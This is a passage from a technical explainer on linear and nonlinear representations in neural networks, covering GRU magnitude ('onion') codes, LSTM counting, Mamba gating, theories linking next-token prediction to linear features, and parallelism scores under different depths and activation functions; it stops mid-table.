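To isolate the mechanism, Csordás and colleagues built a small model with a vector memory h and a separate number s that sets the current scale. At each step the model adds the token's vector, multiplied by s, to the memory:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + sₜxₜ

The scale starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.4 after each token, giving 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. When the model starts to produce output, the scale restarts at −1, so the same rule subtracts instead of adding. A linear layer picks the most prominent token in the memory, and the model feeds that token back in as its next input. The model learns only the token vectors and the output layer. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy on held-out sequences.

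Take the sequence a, b, a, and let the two token vectors be perpendicular and equally long. The memory is

1·a + 0.4·b + 0.16·a = 1.16a + 0.4b

Decoding proceeds as follows:

| Memory | Most prominent token | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16a + 0.4b | a | 1·a |
| 0.16a + 0.4b | b | 0.4b |
| 0.16a | a | 0.16a |

Both occurrences of the repeated token can be recovered, because subtracting the first a at full size leaves the later, smaller a behind. This is why Csordás and colleagues compare the code to an onion.

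This works at every sequence length only if the factor is below 0.5. With a factor of 0.4, all later tokens together contribute at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, which is less than 0.67, so they never outweigh the first. With a factor of 0.6, the sequence a, b, b, b gives b a total of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176 against 1 for a, and the model would start with the wrong token.

A GRU has to produce the scales with its gates. The weights 0.504, 0.27 and 0.10 from the earlier example would work, since 0.27 + 0.10 is less than 0.504. The GRU can also subtract. With a gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.504a, the new state is half of h − 0.504a. Halving the state doesn't change which component is largest, so it doesn't change the choice of token.

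Numerical precision limits how many tokens one coordinate can store this way. By the ninth token, the toy model's scale has shrunk to 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, but bf16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, has steps of about 0.008 for numbers just above 1. Rounding would therefore erase the last few tokens. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless report that GRUs readily used magnitude codes at this precision, possibly because many channels carry redundant copies whose errors average out.

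Codes of this type long predate the GRU. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) discusses a 1999 construction that stores a stack of binary digits in one number, g. To push a 0, it replaces g with g/4 + 1/4, which shrinks everything already stored and adds the new digit at a larger scale. In 32-bit arithmetic, g can hold about 15 zeros. Weiss and colleagues doubted that training would ever find such carefully arranged solutions, but the trained GRUs suggest that it can, at least for short sequences.

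### Why a linear probe cannot read the second position

Suppose every sequence has three tokens, each either a or b. Write c for the coefficient of a in the toy model's memory. The coefficient of b is then 1.56 − c, because the three scales add up to 1.56. Here are the possible values of c:

| | Values of c |
|---|---|
| Position two holds a | 0.4, 0.56, 1.4, 1.56 |
| Position two holds b | 0, 0.16, 1, 1.16 |

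A threshold on c can identify the symbol in position one, because c is at least 1 when that symbol is a and at most 0.56 when it is b. No threshold works for position two. When the eight sequences are sorted by increasing c, the symbols in that position run b, b, a, a, b, b, a, a, so the best threshold classifies only six sequences correctly. In position three the symbols alternate, and the best threshold classifies only five correctly.

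Giving the token vectors more dimensions wouldn't help, because the memory is always 1.56b + c(a − b). The eight states therefore still lie on a line, and a linear function changes at a constant rate along a line. A wide network avoids this problem by giving its channels different gate patterns, since extra channels with the same pattern would leave the eight states on a line.

Like the earlier two-token code, this one is a sum of feature vectors but is not linearly accessible. Switching position one from b to a moves the memory by a − b, and making the same switch at position two moves it by 0.4(a − b). The output of a linear probe for position two would have to change with the second switch but not the first, which is impossible because both move the memory in the same direction.

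A nonlinear probe can in principle read any position, but the number of separate bands of c it must recognise doubles with each position, from two at position two to 256 at position nine. Along a line, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons bends at most once per neuron, so it would need at least 510 neurons to classify position nine perfectly. Peeling takes only nine subtractions, but they must be done in order. Csordás and colleagues call it impossible to isolate the position that belongs to a given scale, which is a fair description of the practical difficulty but too strong for the toy code. They also concede that an onion suits recall in forward or reverse order and doesn't provide access to arbitrary positions.

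### Counting, where size is the value

Magnitude doesn't always cause this problem. An LSTM has a cell c that it updates by

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

where f is a forget gate, i an input gate and c̃ the candidate. The two gates are independent, so the network can set both to 1 in some coordinate and add 1 or −1 at each token. Weiss and colleagues show that this lets an LSTM count without a fixed upper limit. A GRU can't do it that way. Its weights on the old state and the candidate always add up to 1, and tanh keeps the candidate between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves that range.

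They tested this on strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They trained ten-dimensional networks on strings with up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM accepted the right strings up to 256 of each letter. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's, well within its training range. On a test set of random strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87% of the time. Plots of the LSTM's cell show a coordinate rising through the a's and falling through the b's, though somewhat imprecisely.

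A count stored this way in an LSTM's cell is a linear feature in the full sense, because a count of n contributes n times a fixed vector and a single probe vector can recover n. It also meets Olah's condition on scaling, which an onion representation does not. The LSTM's other components receive the cell's value only through a further gate, and usually a tanh, so a count that is exactly linear in the cell may not be linear in the output.

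Weiss and colleagues mention that a GRU could count by repeatedly dividing a coordinate. Halving it at each token gives 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, so the value after n halvings is 2⁻ⁿ rather than a multiple of n. A threshold can still separate small counts from large ones, but neighbouring counts soon become hard to distinguish. A GRU also can't undo the division by doubling, so counting down requires a second coordinate.

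Even when a network stores a count perfectly linearly, a linear readout cannot tell whether the count is even, because the answer alternates along the line, just like the third token in the onion. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, use this to explain why the models they study can keep an unlimited count but cannot determine whether the number of 1s in an arbitrarily long string is even. Typical neural network nonlinearities have great difficulty extracting parity from the count, especially after normalisation.

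### One state or a vector for every position

Like a GRU, attention computes weighted sums over positions, but it recomputes the weights at every step. An attention head keeps a key and a value vector for every earlier token, so an old token can have a weight near 0 at one step and near 1 at the next. A GRU applies its gates as the tokens arrive, and whatever a gate has removed stays removed. Levy and colleagues add that an attention head has one weight per position, while gates have a separate weight for each coordinate.

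*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes attention as effective but inefficient because it doesn't compress its context at all, so the amount it stores grows with the text. A transformer can look up the second token at the second position, so it doesn't need a code that packs several tokens into one vector. It may still create such a code when an attention head mixes several positions.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long strings, while a model with a fixed-size state can't copy strings too long for that state to store. But a lack of capacity doesn't explain the magnitude code in the small GRUs. The longest sequences in those experiments, nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30, contain about 44 bits of information, and 64 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 1,024. The difficulty is arranging the information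 so that the rest of the network can use it.

Mamba is a selective state space model, a recurrent network with a linear update whose coefficients depend on the input. For each channel of its input it keeps several state entries, updated by

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ

and it reads them out with another vector Cₜ. The matrix Āₜ is diagonal, so this is again coordinate-wise gating. The strength of the gate depends on a positive number Δₜ. As *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains, a large Δₜ nearly resets the state in favour of the current input, and a small one preserves it.

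The resemblance to a GRU can be exact. Gu and Dao set Āₜ = exp(ΔₜA) and compute Δₜ as log(1 + eˢ), where s is a linear function of the input plus a constant. With one state entry, A = −1 and B = 1, their formulas give Āₜ = 1 − σ(s) and B̄ₜ = σ(s), so that

hₜ = (1 − σ(s))hₜ₋₁ + σ(s)xₜ

This is the last line of the GRU, with the input itself as the candidate.

Mamba thus keeps the weighted sum, which makes a magnitude code possible. But its gate depends only on the layer's current input. In the first layer, identical tokens have essentially the same gate wherever they occur (a short convolution adds a little local context), so when a token repeats, the latest copy contributes most to the sum. For the first token to contribute most, the gates have to close as the sequence goes on, and a lower layer has to supply the position. A linear recurrence can do this because, as Orvieto and colleagues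 note, a coordinate that adds 1 at every step counts the tokens. When Levy and colleagues gave the LSTM gates that depend only on the current input, along with their simpler candidate, perplexity hardly changed in a medium-sized network (83.3 against 83.9) but rose from 78.8 to 82.9 in a large one.

Mamba also has ways to keep tokens distinct. Different state entries can decay at different rates, which lets a linear map recover the tokens within the limits that Orvieto and colleagues describe. The input also determines which entries a token writes to and which ones the model reads. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) compares these two choices to the keys and queries of attention, but stresses that the gates act through products of successive terms. Mamba can also keep a linear count, because its write strength need not be tied to its decay as a GRU's is. Sarrof and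 colleagues found that Mamba learned several counting tasks on strings of up to 50 symbols, but was less reliable than transformers on longer strings.

Unlike a GRU, Mamba computes its candidate without using the old state. An onion representation doesn't need that dependence, because the toy model's rule, hₜ + sₜxₜ, is already a linear update with no decay and a write strength of sₜ. Csordás and colleagues suspected that magnitude codes could also arise in state space models and transformers, but they tested only GRUs.

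## The argument that next-token prediction produces linear features

Transformers and gated recurrent networks store information differently, but language models of both kinds usually learn by predicting the next token. Both also turn their last activation into probabilities with a softmax over inner products. Several theories derive linear features from this softmax, from the statistics of text or from gradient descent, without modeling the network's intermediate layers. If these theories are right, the choice between gates and an additive stream should have little effect on whether features are linear.

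### Word vectors and ratios of probabilities

The argument began with word vectors like those of Mikolov and colleagues, which come from counts of the words that appear near one another. Methods such as GloVe choose the vectors so that, roughly,

W_i · W_j = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

The right-hand side measures how much more often words i and j occur together than they would by chance. For any third word χ, subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" gives

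(W_king − W_queen) · W_χ = log [p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen)]

Suppose "he" is five times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and also five times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Then the vector differences king − queen and man − woman have the same inner product with the vector for "he". If the ratios also agree for every other word χ, and the vectors W_χ span the space, the two differences must be equal, which gives the analogy "king is to queen as man is to woman".

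Arora and colleagues derived the inner-product formula in 2016 from a model in which writing a text is a random walk through a space of meanings that looks the same in every direction. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that every dimension of such a space would explain an equal share of the word counts, whereas in Wikipedia the shares vary widely.

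### The latent concept model

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, carry this reasoning over to language models. They assume that a set of yes-or-no concepts lies behind the text, and that each combination of concepts has a token of its own. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next token is royal but leaves its gender open. The model gives token y the probability

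p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where f(x) is the context's vector (the last activation), g(y) is the token's unembedding vector, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. As before, the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities is linear in the last activation:

f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)) = log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)]

Now suppose that 10% of the people in a text are royal, that 80% are male, and that the two concepts are independent. After a context such as "Across the street I saw a", which leaves both open, the correct probabilities are 0.08 for "king", 0.02 for "queen", 0.72 for "man" and 0.18 for "woman". Both male tokens are four times as likely as their female counterparts, and log 4 is about 1.39, so

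f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)) = f(x) · (g(man) − g(woman)) = 1.39

If this holds for enough contexts to span the space, the two differences are equal, and king − man + woman = queen.

The log-odds theorem generalises this example. It assumes that, in every context that leaves a concept open, the model gives each pair of tokens differing only in that concept the same log-odds, equal to the concept's overall log-odds. It then follows that the differences between the paired tokens' vectors are parallel after projection onto the space spanned by those contexts. The proof in fact shows that the projected differences are identical, and that they are zero if the concept has even odds, since log 1 = 0. In that case the theorem does not identify a direction for the concept.

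The premise is also stronger than it looks, because it covers contexts where neither word in a pair can come next. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the theory gives "man" and "woman" a probability of zero each, so their true ratio is 0/0 and training doesn't push the model's ratio toward 4. Jiang and colleagues say that the premise holds whenever the concepts are independent, but independence determines the ratio only for pairs that the context allows. In real text, "man" would have some small probability after that phrase, so the ratio would exist, but getting it wrong would barely increase the model's loss.

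For concepts that depend on one another, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, where n is the number of other concepts the concept directly depends on. When n = 12, this limit is 4,096 dimensions, the full width of LLaMA-2-7B, the model they use to test their theory.

### What gradient descent adds

Their second argument uses the contexts that *do* settle the concept. After a context that settles that the next token is male, "queen" should have a probability of zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" further apart. Write v for g(king) − g(queen), w₁ for the vector of a context that settles "male" and w₀ for one that settles "female". Jiang and colleagues simplify the loss to

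exp(−w₁ · v) + exp(w₀ · v)

If w₁ and w₀ stay fixed, this is a two-way classification problem, and a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues applies. Under gradient descent, v grows without limit and its direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the unit vector u that makes the smaller of u · w₁ and −u · w₀ as large as possible. This direction depends only on the contexts, so man − woman, which is trained on the same two contexts, approaches it too, whatever the log-odds are elsewhere.

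For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (0, −1), so that the maximum-margin direction is the diagonal (1, 1). Start with king − queen at (3, 0) and man − woman at (0, 2), which are perpendicular. With very small steps, a coordinate that starts at s reaches log(eˢ + t) after training time t:

| Time | king − queen | man − woman | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 10 | (3.40, 2.40) | (2.40, 2.86) | 0.97 |
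| 100 | (4.79, 4.62) | (4.62, 4.68) | above 0.999 |

Alignment is fast here because the two contexts span the whole plane. The loss has no gradient in directions perpendicular to both, so any initial disagreement in those directions remains. It matters less only as the vectors grow, and they grow only with the logarithm of training time. If each difference also started with a component of length 3 in a dimension of its own, the cosine between the differences at time 100 would be 0.83.

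Jiang and colleagues prove that when the context vectors can also change, the token differences align with one another and with the difference between the two contexts. They assume that the token differences and the context vectors all start perpendicular to one another and equal in length, which is roughly true of random vectors in many dimensions.

The contexts in the training text also matter. In an example with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues train only on contexts for the first two. Differences in the second concept are then parallel among tokens with the same value of the first, but not between tokens with different values of it. If the first concept were royalty and the second gender, king − queen would be parallel to prince − princess but not to man − woman. Separating the two concepts requires a larger set of contexts.

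The two arguments rest on these simplifications, some of which only one of them needs:

| Assumption | In a real language model |
|---|---|
| Concepts are binary | Weekdays and numbers have many values |
| Every combination of concepts has its own token | Many combinations have no token, and words such as "bank" have several meanings |
| A context's vector depends only on the concepts it settles | The last activation can also hold wording, position and material for later tokens |
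| Each context and each token has a freely adjustable vector, as in a lookup table | Shared weights compute the context vectors |
| The loss is exponential and concerns one concept | The loss is cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary |
| The context vectors are fixed, or all vectors start perpendicular and equally long | Both sides change, from whatever start they have |

The exponential loss is probably the least serious of these problems, since the maximum-margin theorem also covers logistic loss, as *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) restates it. The theorem still requires the prediction to be linear in the weights being trained. Freezing one side helps because f(x) · g(y) is linear in g only while f is fixed. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Christos Thrampoulidis uses the actual cross-entropy loss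 and contexts that only a few tokens can follow, but he also keeps the context vectors fixed.

A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), says that the next-token prediction objective and gradient descent compel linear representations to form. That is a stronger claim than these theorems establish, and Jiang and colleagues claim only that the two together "promote" linear representations.

### The simulations

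Jiang and colleagues then trained small models on data that fits their concept model. They drew a random network of dependencies among the concepts, with each conditional probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and sampled combinations of concepts from it. They hid some of the values and trained the models to predict the full combination. Each model was a pair of lookup tables, one of token vectors and one of context vectors, with one dimension per concept. With seven concepts, there were 128 tokens and 2,187 possible contexts.

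They measured the average cosine similarity among the token differences for the same concept, among the context differences, and between the two groups:

| Concepts and data | Tokens | Contexts | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, complete | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7, complete | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10, at most 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10, some combinations and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
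| 12, some combinations and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam made little difference, with averages between 0.91 and 0.996 on complete data.

These concepts were not independent, so linearity evidently doesn't require independence. But the dependencies were mild. Probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 keep the log-odds between −0.85 and 0.85, while contexts that determine a concept's value push the scores apart without limit, so it isn't surprising that the effect of these contexts dominated.

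The context vectors were much less consistent in the rows with missing combinations, which are closest to real language. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger models were undertrained, or that the missing combinations introduced new zero probabilities that pulled the vectors in other directions. Either could be true, but the second explanation would be a problem for the theory because language has many missing combinations.

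The number of dimensions may also have helped. Seven dimensions are exactly enough for one direction per concept, but too few to give each of the 128 tokens a separate direction. Alignment fell only slightly in runs with fewer dimensions than concepts, and no runs had more dimensions than concepts.

### The tests on LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues examined LLaMA-2-7B using 27 concepts from earlier work by Park and colleagues, such as male to female and verb to past tense, each with a list of word pairs. Differences between the unembedding vectors of paired words were partly aligned within a concept and nearly perpendicular between concepts. This pattern agrees with the theory, but other researchers had already found it.

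The new prediction was that context differences should align with token differences for the same concept. Jiang and colleagues tested this on four language pairs, using 150 random samples of book passages in the two languages. They averaged the differences between the passages' vectors and compared the average with the token differences for each of the 27 concepts. For French and Spanish, the average aligned most strongly with the matching concept and related language concepts, and only weakly with unrelated ones. Language is a favourable case because a French passage changes the probability of almost every next token.

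They also used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In one pair, a truck overtakes a bus "because it was going so fast" or "so slow". They compared the difference between the two sentences' vectors with the difference between the vectors of the distinguishing words. The cosine similarity averaged 0.042 for a pair's own words, with a maximum of 0.161, and 0.011 for the words of other pairs, with a maximum of 0.081.

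The theorem predicts a cosine of 1 in the limit, and 0.042 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016 in absolute value, so there is probably some real alignment, but very little. Comparing the Winograd pairs with the 27 concepts gave higher values, up to 0.311 between a sentence pair ending in "woman" and "baby" and the male to female concept, but these are the three best matches from many comparisons. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low values to the complexity of language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension. They consider the partial alignment strong support for the theory, though it supports the predicted sign of the cosine much better than the predicted size.

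### Do equal predictions imply equal geometry?

One can also study linearity without following the training process, by asking whether two models that assign the same probabilities to every next token must share their linear features. Results of this type are called identifiability theorems.

Earlier work had shown that the context vectors of two models with the same next-token distribution differ only by an invertible linear map, if the models have the same number of dimensions and both the context vectors and the token differences span the whole space. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both conditions. Without them, only the part of a context vector that affects the scores has to match in this way. Linear maps keep parallel vectors parallel, so if "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to "lucky" to "luckiest" in the relevant part of one model, it is in the other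 as well. The paper's main theorem is that, under suitable conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in all models with a given next-token distribution or in none.

This result means that, given the softmax formula, the property depends on the distribution a model has learned and not on how the model learned it. It doesn't determine whether "all" or "none" is the right answer for a given concept. There is also a large exception. If we add a coordinate to every context vector, fill it with any function of the text, and set it to zero in every token vector, the predictions stay the same, but parallel differences between context vectors may stop being parallel.

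Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to derive what the last activation contains. They allow concepts with any number of values and don't require every combination to have its own token. Their result is that, approximately,

f(x) = A · [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b

where c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values, and A and b are the same for every context. The activation is thus linear in the logarithms of the model's degrees of belief. A steering vector for gender would work by raising the log-probability of one gender and lowering that of the other.

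The approximation requires that the context and the next token together nearly determine the concepts. It also requires a set of tokens whose vector differences span the space, but which barely change the probabilities of the concepts. Liu and colleagues call the second condition intuitive because each concept can occur with many tokens. But the choice between "king" and "queen" determines the gender, so they could not both belong to that set, and the theory is supposed to explain pairs like these.

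They also tested pretrained models from the LLaMA-2 and Pythia families on the same 27 concepts. For each concept, they computed difference vectors from word pairs and trained a linear classifier on those same pairs. They report that each classifier's weights matched its own concept's difference and not the others. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because a classifier's weights tend to point along the difference between its two classes, and unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

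### The data's share and the loss's share

Korchinski and colleagues look for the cause in the data. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the rest. Take two attributes, royal and male, and suppose that sharing an attribute multiplies the chance of occurring together by 1.5, while differing in it multiplies the chance by 0.5. Relative to chance, the four words then occur together at these rates:

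| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **queen** | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **man** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| **woman** | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The king row minus the queen row is (1.5, −1.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the man row minus the woman row is (0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −1.5), so the analogy fails. After taking the logarithm of every entry, both differences are (1.10, −1.10, 1.10, −1.10), because independent effects multiply and the logarithm turns their products into sums. Korchinski and colleagues prove that with d attributes, the table of logarithms needs at most d + 1 dimensions, and that every analogy is exact in those dimensions. Without the logarithm, analogies can still appear when the effects are weak and similar in strength and the vectors have few dimensions, but extra dimensions bring in products of attributes that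 spoil the analogies.

In their tests on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 19,544 analogies, vectors built from the logarithms always did better than vectors built from the raw rates. Deleting every direct co-occurrence of the tested pairs, such as "king" near "queen", barely reduced accuracy. The model explains this too, because the attribute also affects how both words combine with the rest of the vocabulary.

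These vectors come directly from the table's eigenvectors, without a neural network or gradient descent, so analogies in word vectors don't need the maximum-margin effect. The logarithm comes from the choice of what to fit, not from the text, and in a language model the softmax introduces it. Similarly, in the log-odds theorem of Jiang and colleagues, the independence comes from the data and the logarithm from the softmax. Only the maximum-margin argument attributes linearity mainly to the loss and the optimiser. A simulation with strongly dependent concepts would separate the two explanations better than the mild dependencies that Jiang and colleagues used.

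### Which vectors the softmax constrains

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure "is not specific to the choice of model architecture". Neither their proofs nor their simulated models involve layers, so linear features can evidently arise without them. But they didn't compare architectures, so their work doesn't establish whether a particular kind of layer can prevent or weaken linear features. The inner product followed by a softmax is itself an architectural choice, although nearly all language models share it.

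More importantly, these results concern only the unembedding vectors and the last activation at each position, which together determine the softmax output. A network can predict every next token perfectly and still store the tokens after it nonlinearly, as the onion model from the previous section shows. With 1.16a + 0.4b in memory, a linear layer correctly reads off a as the next token, but the b and the second a are stored in a code that no linear probe can read position by position.

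A transformer's middle layers can also represent information nonlinearly. They may hold a name that the model will need ten sentences later, and the unembedding doesn't act on it there. The theory therefore doesn't explain any linear features that researchers find in those layers.

The theory might extend to attention keys, because an attention head also applies a softmax to inner products. The log of the ratio of two attention weights is therefore linear in the difference between the two keys. If something fixed those ratios, the log-odds argument would imply that the differences between keys are parallel too. But the training text only provides targets for the next-token probabilities, and many attention patterns can produce the same prediction.

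## How depth, initialisation and activation functions change linearity during training

Jiang and colleagues' proofs apply to the end of training, when a concept's directions have aligned. Real training stops before that point, and a network's depth, starting weights and activation function all affect how closely the directions have aligned by then. Studying these effects requires a measure of partial alignment.

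### The abstraction score

Suppose a network sees pictures of squares and circles, each either red or blue. For each of the four kinds, take the average activation in some layer. Among the red pictures, the square average minus the circle average is a vector u_red, and the blue pictures give u_blue in the same way. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine similarity of the two:

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|)

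A score of 1 means shape has the same direction in both colours, 0 means the two directions are perpendicular, and a negative score means the direction partly reverses. Neuroscientists call this measure the parallelism score.

The score predicts whether a probe trained on red pictures will work on blue ones. The simplest such probe reads along u_red. Along that direction, the blue squares and blue circles are α|u_blue| apart on average. If the readings scatter normally around each average with standard deviation σ, and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, the error rate is

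Φ(−α|u_blue| / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With |u_blue| = 4σ, the probe makes 2% errors at a score of 1, 16% at 0.5, 50% at 0 and 84% at −0.5. This calculation moves the threshold to suit the blue pictures. A probe that keeps its old threshold can also fail because colour shifts all the readings.

### The signal mode and the interaction mode

Let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Any four averages can be written as

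m + sS + cC + scX

for some vectors m, S, C and X. The signal mode S is the part of the shape direction that is the same in both colours. The interaction mode X is the part that flips with colour, so u_red = 2(S + X) and u_blue = 2(S − X). If S and X are perpendicular,

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |X|² / |S|²

Here ν is the noise-to-signal ratio, although the "noise" is a systematic interaction rather than random error. If X is half as long as S, then ν = 0.25 and the score is 0.6.

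With no interaction, each average is a sum of feature vectors, as linear representation requires. A feature can still be linearly accessible when the score is lower. If S, C and X are mutually perpendicular, a probe along S separates the average square from the average circle in both colours, but it has to be trained on pictures of both colours.

Inputs and targets have modes too. A network that must output s, c and 0.3sc has a target ratio of 0.3² = 0.09.

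### Where the score ends up

Training can be solved exactly in a small case where a network with one hidden layer and no activation function minimises squared error plus a penalty on large output weights. In this case, the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, so only the hidden layer learns gradually. The data are symmetric between the two shapes and between the two colours.

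Each mode then grows independently. If λ is the strength of a mode in the hidden layer (proportional to its squared length), x and y are its strengths in the inputs and the targets, and a larger γ means a weaker penalty,

dλ/dt = 2γxyλ / (1 + γλ)²

While λ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. Once it is large, growth slows, and λ approaches 2√(xyt/γ). The interaction mode's strength divided by the signal mode's therefore approaches

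r = √(ν_input · ν_target)

and the final score is (1 − r)/(1 + r).

If the input ratio is 0.5 and the target ratio is 0.08, their product is 0.04, so r = 0.2 and the final score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. This is between the inputs' score of 0.33 and the targets' score of 0.85.

If the targets are noise-free, y is zero for the interaction mode. That mode keeps its starting size while the signal mode grows without limit, so r = 0 and the score approaches 1. Noise-free inputs have the same effect. A linear network trained to output just shape and colour therefore ends up with consistent directions even if its inputs mix the two heavily, as long as those inputs contain some signal.

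### Starting small

If the score starts below its final value, it overshoots that value and then declines. In the example, the signal mode's exponential growth rate is 25 times the interaction mode's, so the ratio of the interaction mode to the signal mode soon falls well below 0.2. It returns to 0.2 only in the slow phase that follows.

Smaller starting weights prolong the exponential phase and so increase the overshoot. If the hidden layer starts with the inputs' ratio of 0.5, the equations give:

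| Starting strength of the signal mode (γλ) | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

As the starting strength shrinks, the time the score takes to get close to 1 stays bounded, but the time it spends there grows with the logarithm of one over the starting strength. If the starting strength is small enough, the score can therefore stay near 1 until training stops, even though its limit is lower. A high score at the end of training is not evidence that it would stay high with more training.

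Researchers tested this on small ResNets, using pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres with varying backgrounds, sizes and angles. They set the initial weight variance to values from 0.03 to 30 and trained 20 networks at each. The last layer's highest score during training fell as the variance rose. These networks have convolutions, ReLUs and residual connections, so at least the direction of the effect holds outside the exactly solvable case.

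### Adding layers

For a linear network with L hidden layers that all amplify a given mode equally, the final ratio in the last hidden layer is

ν_last = ν_input^(1/(L+1)) · ν_target^(L/(L+1))

With one hidden layer this is the square root from before. More layers give the targets more weight:

| Hidden layers | Final ratio in the last one | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.74 |
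| 3 | 0.126 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.098 | 0.82 |

The limit is the targets' score, 0.85. Extra layers raise the score here because the targets are more consistent than the inputs, and would lower it if the inputs were more consistent. Within a network, the ratio changes by the same factor from each layer to the next, so the three-layer network has scores of 0.52, 0.67 and 0.78.

The ResNets followed this pattern too. In networks with two, four, six and eight residual blocks, the last layer's score after training rose with depth, and within the eight-block networks, scores rose from the early layers to the late ones. Language models are harder to reconcile with the depth law because they tend to be most clearly linear in their middle layers. A ratio that changes by a constant factor from layer to layer can only rise or only fall, so it can't peak in the middle.

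### Tanh and ReLU

*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compared activation functions in networks with one hidden layer. The simplest task had four clusters of inputs at random positions, two with one label and two with the other. Both tanh and ReLU networks learned the task, and the label was easy to decode from both. But the tanh networks had much higher parallelism scores, and a classifier trained on their representations of some clusters worked better on the others. The ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' arrangement. During training, groupings of the clusters that the networks had not learned to label became easier to decode from the ReLU networks and harder to decode from the tanh networks.

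ReLU and tanh lead to different representations because the slope of the activation function determines how much a neuron learns from each input. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum (its preactivation) is 2 for one input and −0.5 for another with the same label and the same error. ReLU has a slope of 1 at 2 and 0 at −0.5, so the neuron learns only from the first input, to which it already responds, and it specialises. Tanh has slopes of about 0.07 and 0.79, so the neuron learns about 11 times as much from the second input, to which it responds weakly. Its responses within a class become more even, and it comes to respond to the label.

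The advantage of tanh depends on the task. Alleman and colleagues also arranged the clusters as an XOR problem, with each class at opposite corners of a square. No single layer can give the label a consistent direction in this arrangement, and both kinds of network scored low. As they moved the clusters towards a linearly separable arrangement, the tanh networks switched to label-like representations once the shift passed a small threshold, while the ReLU networks changed gradually. Adding enough noise to the training inputs made the tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

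The equations for linear networks also extend to networks that use erf, an S-shaped activation function much like tanh, if they have a single, infinitely wide hidden layer with normally distributed preactivations. The final score for the preactivations is close to the linear network's when the erf curve is shallow and the output penalty is weak. This isn't surprising, because a shallow erf is nearly straight over the relevant range.

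ReLU networks depart much further from the linear law. With noise-free targets, a linear network would always end at a score of 1. If shape and colour are also equally strong, a ReLU network ends at 1 only when the input ratio is at most 1, as with the earlier ratio of 0.5. Its final score is 0.2 at an input ratio of 2.7 and −0.33 at 6.5. For still larger ratios it approaches −1, where the shape direction reverses with colour. ReLU networks are thus more sensitive than linear ones to the structure of the inputs and less sensitive to that of the targets, as Alleman and colleagues found.

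ReLU networks cannot produce some arrangements of representations, however they are trained. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives an example with three inputs, the second midway between the other two. Each neuron's preactivation for the middle input is therefore the average of its preactivations for the outer two. Because ReLU outputs are also never negative, no choice of weights can produce a positive match with one particular pattern of similarities.

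### What the activation function does to a direction

An activation function also changes the score within a single pass through the network. Take a neuron with the preactivation s + c:

| Picture | Preactivation | After ReLU | After tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 2 | 0.96 |
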